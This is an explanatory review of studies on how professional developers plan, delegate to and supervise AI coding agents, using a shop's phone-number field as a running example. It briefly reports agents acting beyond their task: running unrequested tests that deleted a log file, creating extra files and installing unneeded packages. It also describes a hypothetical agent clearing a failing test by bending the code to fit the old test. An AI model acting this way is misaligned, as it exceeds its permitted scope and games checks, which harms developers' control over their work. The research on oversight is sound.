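# How Professional Developers Keep Control over Coding Agents: Interview and Observation Studies

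## Coding agents and the studies of developers who use them

A coding agent is a programming tool that uses a large language model, a system that generates text and code, to carry out tasks in a code editor or terminal. It reads and changes files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, repeating this until it reports that the task is done. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, at first completed the line or function a programmer had begun to type. ChatGPT, released in 2022, answered questions about code in a separate window, and programmers copied the answers into their code by hand. Devin, introduced in 2024, automated more of the cycle of editing, running and fixing code, as do Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and newer versions of Copilot. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer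 site for programmers. In 2025, 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. They found that these developers planned the agent's work, gave it a few steps at a time and checked the results, whereas some people online claim to build large systems by running dozens of agents at once. The "vibe" in the title refers to vibe coding, which means building software by prompting and trying the result, with little or no reading of the code. Control is the developer's power to decide what gets built, how it gets built and what the agent may do. Developers can exercise it before, during or after a run, which is the agent's work on one task from the first instruction until the developer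 accepts or abandons the result.

### One small request from prompt to commit

Suppose a developer who maintains a small shop's website wants an optional phone-number field on the sign-up form. She types a request, called a prompt, into the agent's panel in her editor, asking it to add the field, check the number's format and save it with the customer's other details. The tool passes the prompt to the model along with other material about the project. Cursor, for example, adds the developer's open files and cursor position, which is one reason Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) chose it for their study, *Sharp Tools*. Many projects also contain an instruction file, a text file of standing rules and project facts that the agent reads at the start.

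The model only produces text, so it works on files by writing requests to use tools, such as searching the project for a word, reading a file, changing some lines, or running a command. The surrounding program carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This cycle is called the agent loop. In the shop's case, the first request might be a search for the word "signup", which turns up four places that matter: the page that displays the form, the code that checks what customers type, the server code that receives it, and the definition of the customer table in the database. The agent then reads and edits each of those files, though nobody listed them in advance. Unlike a script, which runs the same steps every time, an agent chooses each step based on the last result.

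The edits alone aren't enough, because the live database has no column for phone numbers yet. The agent next needs to run a command that alters the database. Many tools stop at this point and show the developer the command, which she approves or rejects. Wu and colleagues call this decision action approval. They distinguish it from code review with good reason, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. One of the developers Kumar and colleagues watched lost a log file this way when the agent ran new tests that nobody had asked for. Developers can also turn on auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking each time.

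Suppose she approves. The agent then runs the project's tests, and one fails because it expects the old form, without a phone number. The model receives the error message and could respond by correcting the test or by changing the form until the old test passes. Either would clear the error, but only correcting the test would give her what she wanted.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish three records of a run that the developer can look at when the agent reports that it has finished. The trajectory, which appears while the agent works, is a trace of its searches, file reads, edits and commands. The second record is a written explanation of the change. The third is the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. In Cursor, the developer can accept or reject the diff piece by piece. In Kumar and colleagues' example of a bug fix, the developer spots a function call that the agent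 has changed by mistake, rejects that piece and goes on to the five others. Once she is satisfied, she makes a commit, which records the change in version control, the system that keeps the project's history and lets people return to an earlier state. In a team, the commit usually goes into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code.

One developer whom Huang and colleagues observed wanted users of his program to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. His prompt set out three steps but told the agent to do only the first, which was to add an optional "quality" field to two data types. The agent would then stop after one small edit, and he could look at it before work began on the keyboard shortcuts and the display.

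### What "autonomy" refers to

Writers on coding agents use "autonomy" to mean at least three different things, and the answer for the phone-number field can depend on which meaning is used.

Capability is what the model can do. Researchers often measure it with benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub that people have already solved. Kumar and colleagues point out that these benchmarks score the agent without a developer to consult. A high score suggests that the model could add the phone field unaided, but it doesn't show whether anyone would let it.

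Permission is what the agent is allowed to do, and it depends on settings. The same model can be set to stop before every command in one project, run commands with automatic approval in another, and follow a list of things it must never delete in a third. Wu and colleagues note that many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project, whatever the kind of work. If so, an agent may well have broad permissions during a delicate task only because the developer granted them for an easy one.

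Practice is what developers leave to the agent on an ordinary day, including how big a task they give it, whether they watch, and how much they read afterwards. Settings don't determine this, since a developer with auto-approval on may follow every step, and one who gets a request each time may approve it without reading it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that interviewees working on production software usually gave agents small, well-bounded tasks, which one of them put at a few dozen seconds to a minute of agent time. Another interviewee mentioned runs of 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes. The stakes of the work can produce a difference like that even when the model is the same.

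Agents can become more capable every few months while professionals keep giving them short tasks, because what an agent can do is different from what developers let it do. Surveys, in turn, can measure either developers' attitudes to autonomy or the autonomy they actually grant. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI. Wu and colleagues, who build on that study, wanted to know how much developers actually granted. They first tried an existing scale with five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), but people in the pilot found it slow and hard to interpret, so they replaced it with a scale from 1, close supervision, to 5, independent work. The new scale is easier to answer but less specific, so two people who both choose 4 may have quite different settings and habits.

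### Who took part in the five main studies, and how

Most of the detailed evidence on practice comes from five studies. Three groups of researchers watched developers at work, one interviewed them, and one sent them a questionnaire, although Huang and colleagues did some of each.

The three groups that observed developers all used the think-aloud method, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work on a task while a researcher watches and records. This can reveal developers' reasons, which a keystroke log would not contain. Thinking aloud also disrupts the pace of the work, so Kumar and colleagues did not analyse how long their participants spent on each activity.

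In that study, the researchers had 19 participants use Cursor with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. The participants, who like the researchers worked at Microsoft, used it on open issues (unresolved bug reports and feature requests) in sizable open-source projects they had contributed to before. In sessions of about an hour, they worked on 33 issues and sent the agent 269 prompts. Only three had used Cursor before, so the study mostly shows people in their first hour with an agent, on code they already knew. The researchers also told participants to try to use the AI for everything except small manual changes, because some people in the pilot had switched to editing by hand and never gone back to the agent. The study is therefore a good source on why a session goes well or badly, but a poor one on how much work developers choose to hand over.

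Huang and colleagues let participants choose both the tool and the task. The 13 developers they observed, who had 3 to 25 years of professional experience, worked for 45 minutes in their usual setup and then sat for a half-hour interview. Five worked on production software, three on research and development for their employers, and five on projects outside work. For the survey, the researchers e-mailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub. They received 249 responses, of which 104 came from people with the required experience, and discarded five of those as probably AI-generated. The remaining 99 respondents averaged 12.8 years of professional experience. The survey sample deliberately leans towards enthusiasts, because the researchers wanted answers from people who had put real effort into using agents.

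*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) differs from the other studies by including a drawing exercise. Each of the 19 participants gave a short interview, worked for about 40 minutes on a task of their own, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise an agent, with boxes for the stages and arrows for the steps they repeat. Participants needed three years of professional software development or of graduate-level research in a software-heavy field, and four were graduate students. The researchers compared the diagrams with an older scheme by Sheridan for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots, then applied the result to 102 discussion threads posted on three Reddit developer forums between May and August 2026.

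Dhanorkar and colleagues collected their data only through semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a list of topics but can change the order and pursue an interesting answer. They held 17 interviews in July and August 2025, averaging an hour each, with people who used agents for professional work at least once a week. Thirteen of the 17 had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviewer let each person explain what oversight meant to them instead of defining it. Twelve interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers had not planned this, but developers at other firms hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition. Across this study and that of Kumar and colleagues, 31 of the 36 participants worked at Microsoft, which itself sells coding tools.

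Most of these researchers analyzed their recordings and transcripts by thematic analysis or something close to it. This method involves giving short labels ("codes") to passages that bear on the question, then grouping the codes into broader themes. In the study by Huang and colleagues, two authors each coded part of the material and settled new codes by discussion. Two authors then clustered the codes from the observations and the survey together. Dhanorkar and colleagues coded in three rounds, starting with phrases in the interviewees' own words, such as "set deny lists", then moving to 13 intermediate codes and finally to two overall categories. Each of these steps requires judgment. Kumar and colleagues, who used codebooks of actions instead of themes, checked their coding by having a second author recode one session. They report agreement of 0.92 and 0.89 for their two codebooks on Cohen's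 kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders agree completely. Huang and colleagues decided against such a statistic because they had so much material.

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 current users of many kinds of coding agents, using mostly closed questions. Many of the respondents are not senior professionals. About 43% described themselves as industry developers or interns and 33% as freelance or independent developers, and the largest group by programming experience had three to five years. The researchers recruited 124 of them through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, including 251 from people who had finished the 20-to-30-minute questionnaire suspiciously fast. The survey gives some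 idea of how common the habits found in small interview studies are among users in general, though not among veterans in particular, and it relies on people reporting their own habits correctly.

| Study | Dates | Sample | Tools | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Early 2025 | 19 Microsoft developers, 33 open issues | Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Think-aloud observation, questionnaires before and after | Developers resolved about half of the issues, and did better when they went step by step |
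| Dhanorkar and colleagues | July–August 2025 | 17 agent users, 12 of them at Microsoft | Mostly GitHub Copilot and Cursor | Semi-structured interviews | Oversight begins before the agent starts, and developers aim for efficient checking over perfect checking |
| Huang and colleagues | August–October 2025 | 13 observed and 99 surveyed, all with three or more years in the profession | Mostly Cursor and Claude Code (observed); Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor (surveyed) | Think-aloud observation with interview; survey with many open questions | Experienced developers plan and supervise the agent's work and do not vibe code |
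| Park and colleagues | Published 2026; Reddit threads from May–August 2026 | 19 observed, four of them graduate students; 102 threads | Mostly Claude Code and Codex | Think-aloud observation, workflow diagrams, analysis of forum discussions | Supervision is a cycle of seven linked stages, and effort in one changes the work in the next |
| Wu and colleagues | August–September 2026 | 203 current users of mixed experience | Claude Code (79%), Copilot (59%), Codex (50%); most used several | Online survey | People who review code carefully often approve the agent's actions without a close look |

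The first sessions and the last questionnaires were about a year and a half apart, and the tools changed a good deal in that time. A difference between Kumar and colleagues' participants and Wu and colleagues' respondents may come from the people, the method or the software, and the studies provide no way to separate these causes.

### Four forms of oversight

From their interviews Dhanorkar and colleagues drew a list of four kinds of work that developers do to oversee an agent. In the order in which they occur around a run, and with the shop's phone-number field as the example, they are:

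1. *A priori control*: settings and instructions that direct and limit the agent before the developer gives it the task. The developer might bar it from the live customer database, or record in the instruction file which library the project uses for its forms.
2. *Co-planning*: working out the goal and the approach together with the agent before it starts. The two might settle that the field is optional, which files will change, and that the database comes first. Cutting the task into smaller pieces belongs here, and so does writing a bit of the code as a model for the rest.
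3. *Real-time monitoring*: observing the agent as it works, and pausing or stopping it when it goes wrong. The developer might notice from the trajectory that it has begun to redesign the whole sign-up page.
4. *Post hoc review*: checking and correcting the result after the run, for instance by reading the diff, running tests, trying the form in a browser, or sending the agent back with a list of faults.

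Much of the earlier research on human oversight of AI focused on checking outputs, while this list also covers what happens before a run. It is less certain how far the list reflects the developers' own way of thinking. The interviewer asked explicitly what people did before, during and after the agent's work, which could explain the chronological order, and Dhanorkar and colleagues themselves describe the structure as a useful organising device. The distinction between the first two forms has better support. The researchers at first disagreed about whether to merge them into a single category of control, but they went back to the interviews and kept them separate because setting fixed limits and actively steering an agent turned out to be different activities. Participants also distinguished co-planning from monitoring without being prompted.

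Action approval does not fit neatly into any one of the four categories. The rule that database commands need approval is a priori control, but the developer gives that approval during a run, which they may or may not be watching.

The diagrams that Park and colleagues collected offer a partial check on Dhanorkar and colleagues' categories, since participants divided up their work themselves, though only after the researchers had shown them Sheridan's scheme. The seven stages are Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Plan, Monitor and Review closely match co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. Wait has no counterpart in the earlier categories. Participants insisted that leaving the agent to run while they did something else was a separate stage, not a lax form of monitoring. Teach (telling the agent what to correct) and Manual Fix (correcting it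 oneself) separate activities that Dhanorkar and colleagues put under review. In Update Assets, developers record lessons from one task in instruction files and other lasting documents, which become part of the a priori control for the next task by setting its limits and rules.

Neither scheme separately covers the first decision, which is whether to give the agent the task at all.

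## Choosing which tasks to hand over

Most evidence on how developers decide which tasks to delegate comes from surveys and interviews. Observation is less useful here because participants have already agreed to use an agent, so the tasks they would have kept for themselves never come up.

### Tasks that developers call suitable or unsuitable

The survey by Huang and colleagues gives the most detailed list of tasks that developers consider suitable or unsuitable for agents. The 99 respondents described the last task they had used an agent for and rated how suitable it was. They also named tasks they preferred to do with agents and tasks they preferred to do without them. The researchers sorted the answers into 89 kinds of task, from broad ("complex tasks") to narrow ("writing tests"). For each kind, they counted how many respondents described it as suitable for agents and how many as unsuitable.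 They published the counts for the 59 kinds that came up in at least five responses.

They then classed a kind of task as "maybe suitable" if favourable mentions outnumbered unfavourable ones by at least 2.5 to 1, as "maybe unsuitable" if unfavourable mentions outnumbered favourable ones by more than 2.5 to 1, and as "controversial" otherwise. Writing tests received 19 favourable mentions and 2 unfavourable ones, or 9.5 to 1, so it is maybe suitable. General debugging had 12 favourable and 8 unfavourable, or 1.5 to 1, which makes it controversial. High-level planning, such as deciding on a system's architecture, is also controversial, with 23 unfavourable mentions and 13 favourable ones, or about 1.8 to 1. Business logic, the rules specific to an organisation, such as when a shop gives refunds, had 15 unfavourable mentions and 2 favourable ones, or 7.5 to 1, so it is maybe unsuitable.

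| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable | Ratio | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 | none against | Maybe suitable |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 | 14 to 1 for | Maybe suitable |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 | 9.5 to 1 for | Maybe suitable |
| General refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 18 | 3 | 6 to 1 for | Maybe suitable |
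| Starting a new project | 10 | 4 | 2.5 to 1 for | Maybe suitable |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 | 1.5 to 1 for | Controversial |
| High-level plans | 13 | 23 | 1.8 to 1 against | Controversial |
| Producing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 | 4.6 to 1 against | Maybe unsuitable |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 | 5.3 to 1 against | Maybe unsuitable |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 | 5.7 to 1 against | Maybe unsuitable |
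| Business logic or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 | 7.5 to 1 against | Maybe unsuitable |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 | none for | Maybe unsuitable |

The researchers say they chose the threshold by their own judgment. The choice affects borderline tasks such as starting a new project, which would have been labelled controversial with one fewer favourable mention. The labels for writing tests and writing business logic would not change under any reasonable threshold.

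The counts show how many respondents mentioned a task, not how often agents succeed at it. At most 36 of the 99 respondents mentioned high-level planning, for or against, so most expressed no view on it. Someone who tried an agent once on legacy code counts as much as someone who has tried for months. The counts also mix what agents can't do with what developers don't want them to do, because one of the questions was about preference. The 12 mentions against replacing human decisions probably reflect views about who should decide more than failed attempts.

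Some of the labels also partly depend on how well the agent did. Simple debugging did much better (12 to 3) than general debugging, which fits the idea that agents struggle with harder tasks, but a developer may well call a bug simple because the agent fixed it.

The disagreement about planning may be smaller than it looks. Respondents were fairly positive about brainstorming with agents (11 to 5), and all six who mentioned talking problems through with them approved. One respondent kept high-level planning off his list of tasks for agents but still used them to find his blind spots. Another developer with the same habit could easily have listed planning as suitable, thinking of getting help with a plan rather than handing it over. The count would then record the two as disagreeing, even though they work in much the same way.

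With legacy code, the complaint is about what the agent doesn't know. One respondent said that it often wrote new code for things the project's core libraries could already do. A task's size is a less reliable guide to whether it suits an agent. Respondents mostly considered big tasks unsuitable (1 to 7), but one developer observed by Huang and colleagues said that agents had helped him move a project to React, a popular library for building web pages, in three days. He thought it would have taken him two weeks alone. The researchers suspect that it went well because React is common and the existing code gave the agent something to follow. If they are right, a big task with many known examples can be a better candidate than a small one that depends on unwritten rules.

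Where the code will end up also seems to matter. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers gave agents short tasks for production code and longer ones for prototypes. An interviewee who builds demos was happy to let the agent "just run wild" when the design didn't matter. Another, working on part of a larger system, insisted on knowing what every line did because colleagues would make decisions based on his account of the code. A developer might therefore hand over a whole sign-up form for a demo, but only small pieces of the same form for a shop's live system. Heavy users also gave agents longer tasks, of 15 to 20 minutes in one case, but that figure dates from the summer of 2025 and is a poor guide to how long runs last now.

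### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, studied its own staff in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers. Of these, 68 answered posts in internal chat channels, and 64 responded after the researchers directly messaged 207 people across 20 teams. The researchers interviewed the first 53 who responded and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. The participants had early access to good tools and knew them well, but they were also assessing their employer's product, and the survey wasn't anonymous, since the first item on the questionnaire (Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*) asks for the respondent's name.

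The interviewees had developed rules of thumb for delegating. They gave Claude work they could check quickly, self-contained parts of a project, and code whose quality didn't matter much, such as throwaway scripts. They also gave it dull work, and one said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to use Claude. Several delegated tasks they knew little about, provided the tasks were simple. One engineer left most of his infrastructure problems to Claude because he didn't know Linux well.

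Other rules covered tasks that weren't worth handing over. One person rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem": Claude lacked much of what he knew about his team's code, and writing it all down could take longer than doing the task himself. The interviewees also kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on knowing the organisation or on what they called taste.

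Many engineers expected the boundary between the tasks they hand to Claude and the tasks they keep to move. One compared this to his use of Google Maps, at first only for routes he didn't know, then for routes he mostly knew, and finally for his daily commute. The transcripts fit this expectation, with code design and planning rising from 1.0% of Claude Code use in February to 9.9% in August. These figures are shares of use, so they don't measure how much total planning with Claude grew. They also don't distinguish between engineers who let Claude make the plan and those who only discussed their own with it.

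In the study's two best-known results, respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Most of the gap arises because respondents answered separate questions about how much of their work "involves" Claude and how much they "could currently fully delegate" to it. An engineer who asks Claude to explain an error message and then fixes the bug herself has done work that involves Claude without delegating any of it.

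The lower figure is also imprecise. Respondents chose among five bands, and the lowest, 0–20%, covers both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate almost a fifth of their work. The question was about what they could hand over, which may be more or less than they did. It also left "fully delegate" undefined, and Anthropic notes that some people may have taken it to mean no checking and others light checking. The interviews make it believable that engineers fully delegate only a small share of their work, since those interviewed described going back and forth with Claude and checking its results. But nobody measured how much work engineers handed over without checking.

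### How much depends on the task and how much on the developer

A year later, Wu and colleagues asked a broader group of users when they chose to work without an agent. The most common answer, from 59%, was when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. These answers are similar to the ten-minute rule and the cold start problem at Anthropic. But 51% worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Better agents could make more of the quick jobs worth delegating, but users would still have this reason to work without one.

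Respondents also rated, on the survey's five-point scale, how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 development activities. Wu and colleagues count a 4 or 5 as high autonomy. Respondents most often gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often in security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). That order broadly agrees with the suitability counts, but the gap between top and bottom is only 19 percentage points, and answers varied widely within each activity. For example, 12% of respondents closely supervised the agent in testing, and 13% let it work independently in planning.

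The researchers divided the variance in the ratings, a measure of how widely they are spread, into three parts. Differences between developers in how much freedom they give agents across all activities account for 27.6% of the variance, and differences between the activities' average ratings account for 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% is unexplained.

The 2.1% covers only the differences between tasks that most developers share, so the task could still matter to each developer. Suppose that Ana rates testing 5 and planning 2, while Ben rates testing 2 and planning 5. The activity matters a great deal to both of them, but both developers average 3.5, and so do both activities. The calculation would find no difference between developers or between activities, and all the variance would be unexplained. Wu and colleagues say that the 70.3% of variance left unexplained in their study may include patterns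 like this, along with factors they didn't measure and errors in the ratings. They can't separate these because each person rated each activity only once.

The activities are also broad. "Testing" could mean checking one small function or planning tests for a whole payment system, and a developer who treats these differently still has to give one number for both.

Temperament doesn't fully explain the 27.6% either. Around 38% of the respondents worked on production systems and 32% on systems where a failure could hurt people or disrupt operations. If someone who only builds prototypes gives high ratings throughout, the calculation counts that as a difference between developers, though the cause may be the work. The share also includes differences in how people use the rating scale.

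The survey of 448 Microsoft developers on which Wu and colleagues build also found big differences between people. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked the developers what they would let AI do across their daily work, including mentoring and talking to clients. The data appear to come from a July 2025 survey that *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), by four of the same researchers, also uses. Both papers describe e-mailing 8,000 developers and getting 860 usable responses. Choudhuri and colleagues then dropped 412 of these because their written answers had no real content, so the remaining sample may lean towards people with more to say about AI.

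They used a scale with five levels:

1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
5. AI acts on its own.

The median answer was level 3, and 74% of the 1,535 coded answers were at that level or below. So most of these developers would let AI write the code or the test, but wanted to approve it before it was used.

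Respondents wrote about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle, but they never saw this scale. Three language models then followed fixed rules to assign each answer a level by majority vote. Two researchers coded a sample themselves and agreed closely with the models. That agreement is good evidence that the rules are clear, but it can't show that a developer who wrote two sentences about code review would have picked level 3 if asked.

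As in the other surveys, people were more cautious about design. The odds of accepting a higher level were 58% lower for design and planning than for ordinary development work, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that includes mentoring, learning and communication. The odds were 67% higher for "quality and risk", which combines testing, code review and security. Wu and colleagues asked about testing and security separately and found them near opposite ends of their list, so the combined category may hide a difference between them.

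How developers felt about a task also mattered slightly. Those who felt more accountable for the outcome were less willing to let AI produce the work rather than only advise. Those who identified more with a task were less willing to make their approval optional, while those who found it more demanding were more willing. People with more AI experience and a greater tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy in general, but years of software experience made no clear difference.

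All of these factors together, including the kind of work, explained only 7% of the variation in the accepted level. Adding a personal baseline for each developer to the model raised the figure to 49%. This seems to strongly support Wu and colleagues' finding that the developer mattered more than the activity, although some of the increase may come from the method. One person's reply often produced several coded answers, so a sweeping sentence such as "AI should do all of it" could put a whole set of tasks at the same level.

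The two surveys may also differ because one asked about accepting autonomy and the other about granting it. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task. This is plausible, especially where one permission setting covers a whole project. But the surveys also differ in their samples, dates and scales, and nobody has yet asked the same developers both questions.

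### Questions to ask before delegating

The reasons that developers give amount to a fairly short list of questions, though none of these researchers recorded developers going through a checklist. The developer who wants a phone-number field on her shop's sign-up form could ask all of these questions.

1. *Would it be quicker to do it myself?* The field affects four files and a database, so describing it is probably faster. Correcting a spelling mistake on a button probably isn't worth a prompt.
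2. *Can I say clearly what I want?* An optional field that checks the number's format is clear enough. "Make sign-up better" is not, and the seven people in Huang and colleagues' survey who mentioned vague or open-ended tasks all considered them unsuitable.
3. *Can the agent find out what it needs to know?* It can see how the other fields work by reading the code. It can't see that the shop's delivery company rejects foreign numbers if only the owner knows this.
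4. *How will I check the result?* She can submit the form with a valid number and an invalid one, then look at what the database has saved.
5. *What would a mistake cost?* A badly placed box on the page costs very little. A faulty change to the live customer table could lose data, so she might delegate the form and make the database change herself.
6. *Do I want to do this myself, or do I need to understand it?* For a phone-number field, probably not. If she is trying to learn about databases, she might write that part by hand even though the agent could do it faster.

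The answers can conflict, most obviously when the work is unfamiliar. An agent may save the most time there, but the developer is also less able to judge the result. Some of the engineers at Anthropic used Claude mainly outside their own field to save time, while others preferred to use it where they could follow everything it did. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea that a talented junior might have and that only someone with experience would recognise as a problem. Some of the engineers delegated unfamiliar work only when it was also simple, which lowers this risk but requires judging how simple a task is before knowing much about it.

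## Planning the work and cutting it into steps

Most of the experienced developers in these studies planned what to build, and in what order, before the agent changed any code. They differed in who wrote the plan, what it included, and how much of it the agent carried out before they looked at the result.

### Who writes the plan

Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers and found that all 11 who had a new feature to design controlled the design. The other two spent their sessions debugging. Of the 11, eight wrote the plan themselves, two had the agent draft one and then revised it, and one wrote a plan and asked the agent to polish it. Their reasons included meeting stakeholders' requirements and protecting proprietary information. One of the two who revised a draft was building a login system, which was outside their usual field. This developer always reviewed the plan to make sure they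 could test each piece together with the rest, a check that takes general engineering experience more than knowledge of login systems.

More developers may now let the agent write the first draft of the plan, because tools have made this easier. Cursor, which six of the 13 used, added a "plan mode" only in early October 2025, as Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues note in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026). The fieldwork was nearly over by then. In a plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes a plan, but changes nothing until the developer approves it. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a similar mode for spreadsheets, in which the agent also asks clarifying questions so that users can catch wrong assumptions early.

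*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how one coding tool plans its work. The main agent passes the request to a second agent, the planner, which has no tools for changing the project's files. The planner writes a plan with seven parts: the goal, the context, the files to modify, the files to create, the steps, how to verify the result, and the risks. The developer then approves the plan or sends it back with comments. In an earlier design, the main agent switched itself into and out of planning, but it sometimes failed to switch back and couldn't edit anything until someone intervened.

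Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described co-planning as something like a negotiation. One would ask the agent why it wanted two classes (units of code that combine data and functions) or why it had arranged the folders a certain way. Another wrote the few central lines of code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point. A third began with a written specification, had one agent research and explain it, and questioned that agent until the conversation held enough context. The developer then had a final agent turn it all into the prompt for the coding run.

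They put in this effort partly because agents fill the gaps in a plan inconsistently. One interviewee had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a project. The agent would make an important technical choice in one part, forget it, and choose differently hours later, so the parts didn't fit together.

Developers still disagree about whether agents should draft plans at all. Huang and colleagues' survey respondents leaned against using agents for high-level plans but favoured using them to plan a single feature, by six to three. Nine answers are too few to show much, but the difference makes sense. A developer can check a plan for one feature against the code it refers to, while a plan for a whole system depends on facts about the organisation that the agent often lacks. One of the three opponents said that the agent's planning "went off the rails frequently".

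Developers also use agents to criticise plans. One observed developer had asked the agent to challenge his proposals. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer had Claude write the plan and Codex review it until the two agreed. This may well catch careless mistakes, but both models can lack the same information, so their agreement is weak evidence that the plan is right.

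### What goes into a plan

Huang and colleagues sorted the information in the observed developers' prompts into 43 kinds and published the ten most common. Their example prompt contains seven of the ten. It comes from participant P3, the developer who wanted to let users score annotations from 1 to 4. The researchers didn't test what happens when a kind of information is missing, but it is fairly easy to infer what problems each part of this prompt could prevent.

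| Kind of context | What P3 told the agent | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Users can score annotations from 1 to 4, and saving stores the scores with the other data | Scores that appear on the screen but vanish when the user closes the program |
| Object the program deals with | The scores belong to annotations | A score for the whole document |
| Interaction | The user hovers over an annotation and presses 1, 2, 3 or 4 | A new menu or a row of buttons |
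| Interface term | A small bubble at the bottom left of each highlight shows the score, and the annotations panel stays as it is for now | Changes to parts of the screen that he wanted to leave alone |
| Technical term | The two data types that need an optional "quality" field, and the existing function that handles keyboard shortcuts | A second shortcut system next to the one the program already has |
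| File | The code that responds to the keys goes in a named file | Code in a place where nobody would look for it |
| Step in the plan | Of the three steps (data types, keys, display), do only the first now | A large change built on a faulty first step |

The order of the steps matters too, because the keys and the display both depend on the "quality" field. If P3 had noticed only at the end that the field should hold something else, the agent would have had to change all three parts.

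The prompt doesn't explain why users need the scores or how the agent should test the result, both of which other plans include. Seven of the 13 developers gave the purpose of a feature in their prompts. P3 checked the result himself by reading the diffs and trying out the interface.

Plans that developers save with their code often cover testing. In May 2026 Abubakar and colleagues searched 36,710 GitHub projects and found 85 plan files in ten of them. Of these files, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 had one on which files to change, and 40 had one on testing. The researchers suggest that a plan without all three is probably too thin to guide an agent. More than half of the 85 don't meet that standard, though some may mention tests under another heading, and nobody has checked whether the thinner plans led to worse code. One developer contributed 67 of the files, so the counts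 mostly describe that person's habits.

A plan can also specify what the agent should leave alone. Eight of the developers Huang and colleagues observed said that agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. To prevent this, some of the Reddit users list "non-goals" next to their goals. One writes a "change contract" that names the files the agent may change, the behaviour to expect, and what the agent must not touch. For the phone-number field, such a contract might allow changes to the four relevant files and forbid changes to how passwords work. Limits that apply to every task fit better in the instruction file.

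### How much the agent does at once

Two of the observed developers had plans of 70 and 71 steps, both built with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. The others mostly had much shorter plans and also worked through them in small pieces. Huang and colleagues found that the median developer averaged 1.8 steps per prompt.

Two developers went well beyond this. One put 13 steps in a single prompt, and the other put 12. The first averaged five steps per prompt and had the agent write tests for every change, which may have made larger batches easier to check.

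One researcher counted the steps by hand, treating each to-do item, command or question as a step. The figures therefore don't measure the amount of work, since "rename this variable" and "build the login page" would each count as one step. A long prompt doesn't necessarily mean a big task either. One developer's largest prompt or plan was 558 words long but contained only three steps, so most of it must have been explanation.

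Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees cut tasks up so that each piece would affect few other parts of the program and could be tested separately. A small piece also leaves the agent less to decide. One interviewee said that when an agent has to make a decision without knowing the rest of the application, it tends to build something that doesn't fit in well. With the phone-number field, the developer could have the agent add the database column first, then the server code, then the form, and could check each part before going on.

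The pieces of work that developers give agents have probably grown since 2025. In that year, one of Huang and colleagues' survey respondents said that he had needed to break tasks down quite small a few months earlier, but that the new models were surprisingly good at larger ones. In the Reddit threads from the summer of 2026, one developer claimed that good plans let agents run "for days without interruption", and another that a tight enough plan needed only a single pass. Nobody has verified these claims, and 96 of the 102 threads come from forums devoted to Claude Code or Codex, where enthusiasts are likely to gather. Other users in the same threads still preferred small pieces. One broke features down further than when coding by hand and reported better results.

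### Whether working in steps helps

Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of giving an agent an issue. In one-shot work, the developer gave the agent the entire issue description and asked it to solve it. In incremental work, the developer divided the issue into smaller tasks and moved on to the next task only when satisfied with the previous one. Ten of the 17 participants who worked on GitHub issues took the one-shot approach.

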